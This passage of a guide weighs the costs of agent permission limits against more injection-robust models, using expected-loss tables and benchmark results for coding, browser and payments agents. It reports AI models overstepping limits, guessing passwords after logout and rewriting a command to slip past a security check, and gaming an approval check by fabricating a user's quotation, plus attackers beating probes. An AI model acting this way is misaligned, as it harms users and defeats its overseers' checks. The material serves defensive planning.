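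Most of the cost of the limits is usually people's time. Suppose a clerk spends five hours a week writing the supplier emails the agent may no longer send. At $45 an hour for 50 weeks, that costs $11,250. Checking 20 changes of bank details at $50 each adds $1,000, and building and testing the limits adds $6,000 a year. The total is $18,250, well below $36,800.

It helps to work out the cost of each limit separately. Blocking emails to suppliers accounts for most of the $18,250, while requiring a purchase order costs little and prevents large losses. If that total were too high, the company could let the agent email registered suppliers and keep the payment limits.

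Controls may also do harm that doesn't appear in the accounts. OpenAI warns that when they make legitimate work difficult, they can push people toward less governed tools. A clerk tired of refusals might paste invoices into a personal chatbot, where none of the company's limits apply.

### Persistent attackers, and agents that don't overreach

The example assumes that each hostile email is a single try. To allow for persistent attackers, let N be 10 attackers who each get about 15 tries and stop after one success. The chance that each attacker succeeds might then be 20 percent, or 2 percent with the better model. These match the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 within 15 tries on the July benchmark.

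The table shows the expected harm for this case and for an agent that never overreaches, with everything else as before.

| What the company buys | Original example | Persistent attackers | No overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $440,000 | $60,000 |
| Better model | $46,000 | $80,000 | $6,000 |
| Limits | $20,000 | $88,000 | $12,000 |
| Both | $9,200 | $16,000 | $1,200 |

The better model now prevents slightly more harm than the limits in both new cases. With these figures and equal costs, the model becomes the better single purchase once p is above 16 percent. But persistent attackers also make buying both more worthwhile. Adding the limits after the upgrade still prevents $64,000 of harm, and adding the upgrade after the limits still prevents $72,000.

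If the agent never overreaches, the limits prevent only $4,800 in losses once the better model is in place, less than their $18,250 cost. Each overreach a year adds $16,000 to what they prevent, so they pay for themselves if the agent overreaches about once a year. For this company, measuring M would be more useful than estimating p more precisely. A company that couldn't survive a $200,000 loss should still set a cap, whatever the averages are.

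These calculations assume the two measures work independently. That is reasonable for a payment cap, which doesn't need to recognise an attack, but two measures that both try to stop the same attacks can overlap. In the September coding tests, probes cut the newer Shade's success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, and switching to Sonnet 5 without probes cut it to 19.47 percent. If the two reductions were independent, the rate for Sonnet 5 with probes would have been about 4 percent, but Anthropic reports 15.76 percent, so most of the attacks that beat Sonnet 5 also got past the probes.

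### A procedure for choosing

A team can turn this into a routine:

1. Remove any access the task doesn't need. This costs almost nothing in usefulness, so it doesn't have to compete with other measures.
2. Estimate N, p, L, M and D, with a low and a high value for each.
3. List the possible measures and their yearly costs, including lost work.
4. Work out how much harm each would prevent given what is already in place, subtract its cost, and buy the one with the largest net saving.
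5. Recalculate for the rest, and stop when none of them saves more than it costs.

If the best choice differs between the low and high estimates, the team should first measure whatever causes the difference. If safeguards only work together, such as a cap on each payment and a cap on the total, the team should count them as one.

For four common deployments, the likely answers are:

| Deployment | Buy first | Switch when | Measurement that could change the choice |
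|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research assistant | A more robust model | Someone wants to connect private files | How often planted pages change its answers |
| Coding agent | A sandbox and a rule against merging its own code | The sandbox has passed its tests | How many planted faults reviewers catch |
| Browser agent logged in to accounts | Probes, an action classifier and a robust model | One account could lose more than the company can afford | How often attackers who target the safeguards succeed |
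| Payments agent | Limits in the payment system | Most of the remaining loss comes from payments the limits allow | How often it overreaches on ordinary invoices |

#### Read-only research assistant

An assistant that can only read public web pages has little access left to cut. The main danger is that a planted page leads it to give its user a false answer, which permission settings can't block.

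A cheap model can be robust. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but mostly when operating a screen, which an assistant that reads pages as text doesn't need to do.

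Those tests count only harmful actions. To measure misleading answers, the team could ask the assistant the same 100 questions twice, once with only genuine pages and once with some planted ones, and count how many answers get worse. If many get worse even with a strong model, it would be better to pay someone to check the sources behind important answers.

The priorities change if the assistant also gets access to private files, because it then has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The company should then reduce what the assistant can do before trying to make it harder to subvert. For example, it could use one session for web research and another, with no outside connection, for private files.

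#### Coding agent

A sandbox is a good first step because most coding tasks need few outside addresses and no production credentials. Relying on the model and probes without a sandbox looks weak against a persistent attacker. Even with probes running, the newer Shade succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5.

A sandbox also helps with overreach. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model had once rewritten a command so that a malfunctioning security check wouldn't recognise it. Auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model responses it monitored. At that rate, a company with a million responses a year could still have up to 100 such attempts. Filtering commands for forbidden wording is therefore a poor substitute for keeping valuable credentials out of the agent's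 environment.

Once the sandbox works, the remaining danger is mostly in the code the agent proposes. The team can add harmless but realistic faults to some proposed changes, remove them before anything goes live, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 95 out of 100, a better model would prevent little additional harm. If they catch 50, a better model or more automated tests would probably be worth the money.

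The team should also count the tasks the sandbox stops. If a third of them need a blocked address, allowing a few trusted addresses is safer than keeping the block until developers turn the sandbox off.

Before paying for a more robust model, the company should find out which model will answer its requests. In Gray Swan's September benchmark, Anthropic's filters sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8. The share may be much smaller in ordinary programming, but the company can ask for the figure or measure it.

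#### Browser agent logged in to accounts

Most websites let a logged-in browser do nearly everything its user can do, so it is hard to give an agent access to only part of an account. Safeguards and the model therefore matter more here than for a payments agent, and the browser test suggests turning on the safeguards first.

Whether that is enough depends on the account. Suppose the agent meets 20 hostile pages a year and each has a 2.3 percent chance of succeeding, the rate that the browser test couldn't rule out. If a successful attack on a shopping account would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $460 a year. For an account where it would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $230,000 a year. The company could reasonably let the agent use the first account but should keep it out of the second.

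Logging an agent out of an account may not keep it out. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. A valuable account should require a second proof of identity that the agent can't get, such as a code sent to a phone.

The 2.3 percent figure covers only attacks like those in the test, so a company that uses many browser agents should pay testers to attack them with the safeguards on. If the testers succeeded a fifth of the time, the expected loss on the shopping account would rise to $4,000 a year, and asking the user to confirm each purchase might then be worthwhile. The testers should also run ordinary tasks and record how many the safeguards block, since the published results don't include that.

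#### Payments agent

Here, the company should set limits first because the payment system can enforce them exactly and they also reduce losses from overreach. In the original example, they cost $18,250 and prevent $80,000 of harm. If a more robust model costs no more to run, the company should also upgrade, but it shouldn't wait to set the limits.

Once the limits are in place, the remaining losses come from payments the limits allow, such as paying for goods that never arrived. Some of these losses depend on whether the model believes a false claim, and ordinary injection scores may not measure this well. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. But Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The company should test its agent with false claims about approvals and deliveries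 before choosing between models like these.

The clerk should send any approval directly to the payment system, because a payments agent that passes it on could fabricate it. In one case Anthropic found, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written.

If months of records show few refused or reversed payments, the company may want to raise its limits. OpenAI recommends confirming that monitoring and recovery still work before expanding access, and prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. For example, the company could double the daily cap for the last week of the month, when most invoices fall due, and have it reset automatically afterward.

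### Choices for a model developer

A developer has to add up the effects across all its customers. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like the one in the original example, and half already have limits. Making the model ten times as robust would prevent $54,000 of harm a year for each customer without limits and $10,800 for each customer with them, a total of $32.4 million a year.

The developer can't choose each customer's payment cap, but its payment tool could refuse to run until the customer has set one. If such defaults gave the other 500 customers the same limits, they would prevent $40 million of harm. Subtracting costs of $18,250 per customer would leave a net benefit of about $30.9 million. With these figures, better defaults are worth nearly as much as a tenfold improvement in robustness, and they might take far less computing power.

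Before starting either project, the developer should look for weak points in what customers actually receive. In the September browser test, 29 of about 1,100 tries on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. Twenty of those successes were against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in 11 percent of tries. About one in six tries against Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the rest. The filters may have sent Opus 4.8 unusually difficult cases, so a better replacement might not prevent all 20 successes. Still, replacing Opus 4.8 would probably help more than training Fable 5.1 further, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

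Mistakes in training can also take little effort to fix. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded models for guessing credentials, and that the behaviour had spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from later training. Checking exercises for such mistakes can reduce overreach, which training against prompt injection mostly does not address.

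To choose between more training and more safeguards, a developer needs a better version of the browser test. The developer would test the model alone, with probes only, with the action classifier only, and with both, giving attackers equal time to adapt to each version and counting completed tasks as well as successful attacks. If the classifier alone stopped nearly every attack without blocking much work, the next unit of effort should probably go into the classifier. If attackers soon learned to get past it, training and firmer limits would deserve more effort.

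The right order can be different when the developer uses its own agents. For hacking tests like those that led to the break-ins Anthropic found, the developer should work on isolation first and check that the isolation works before the model starts.
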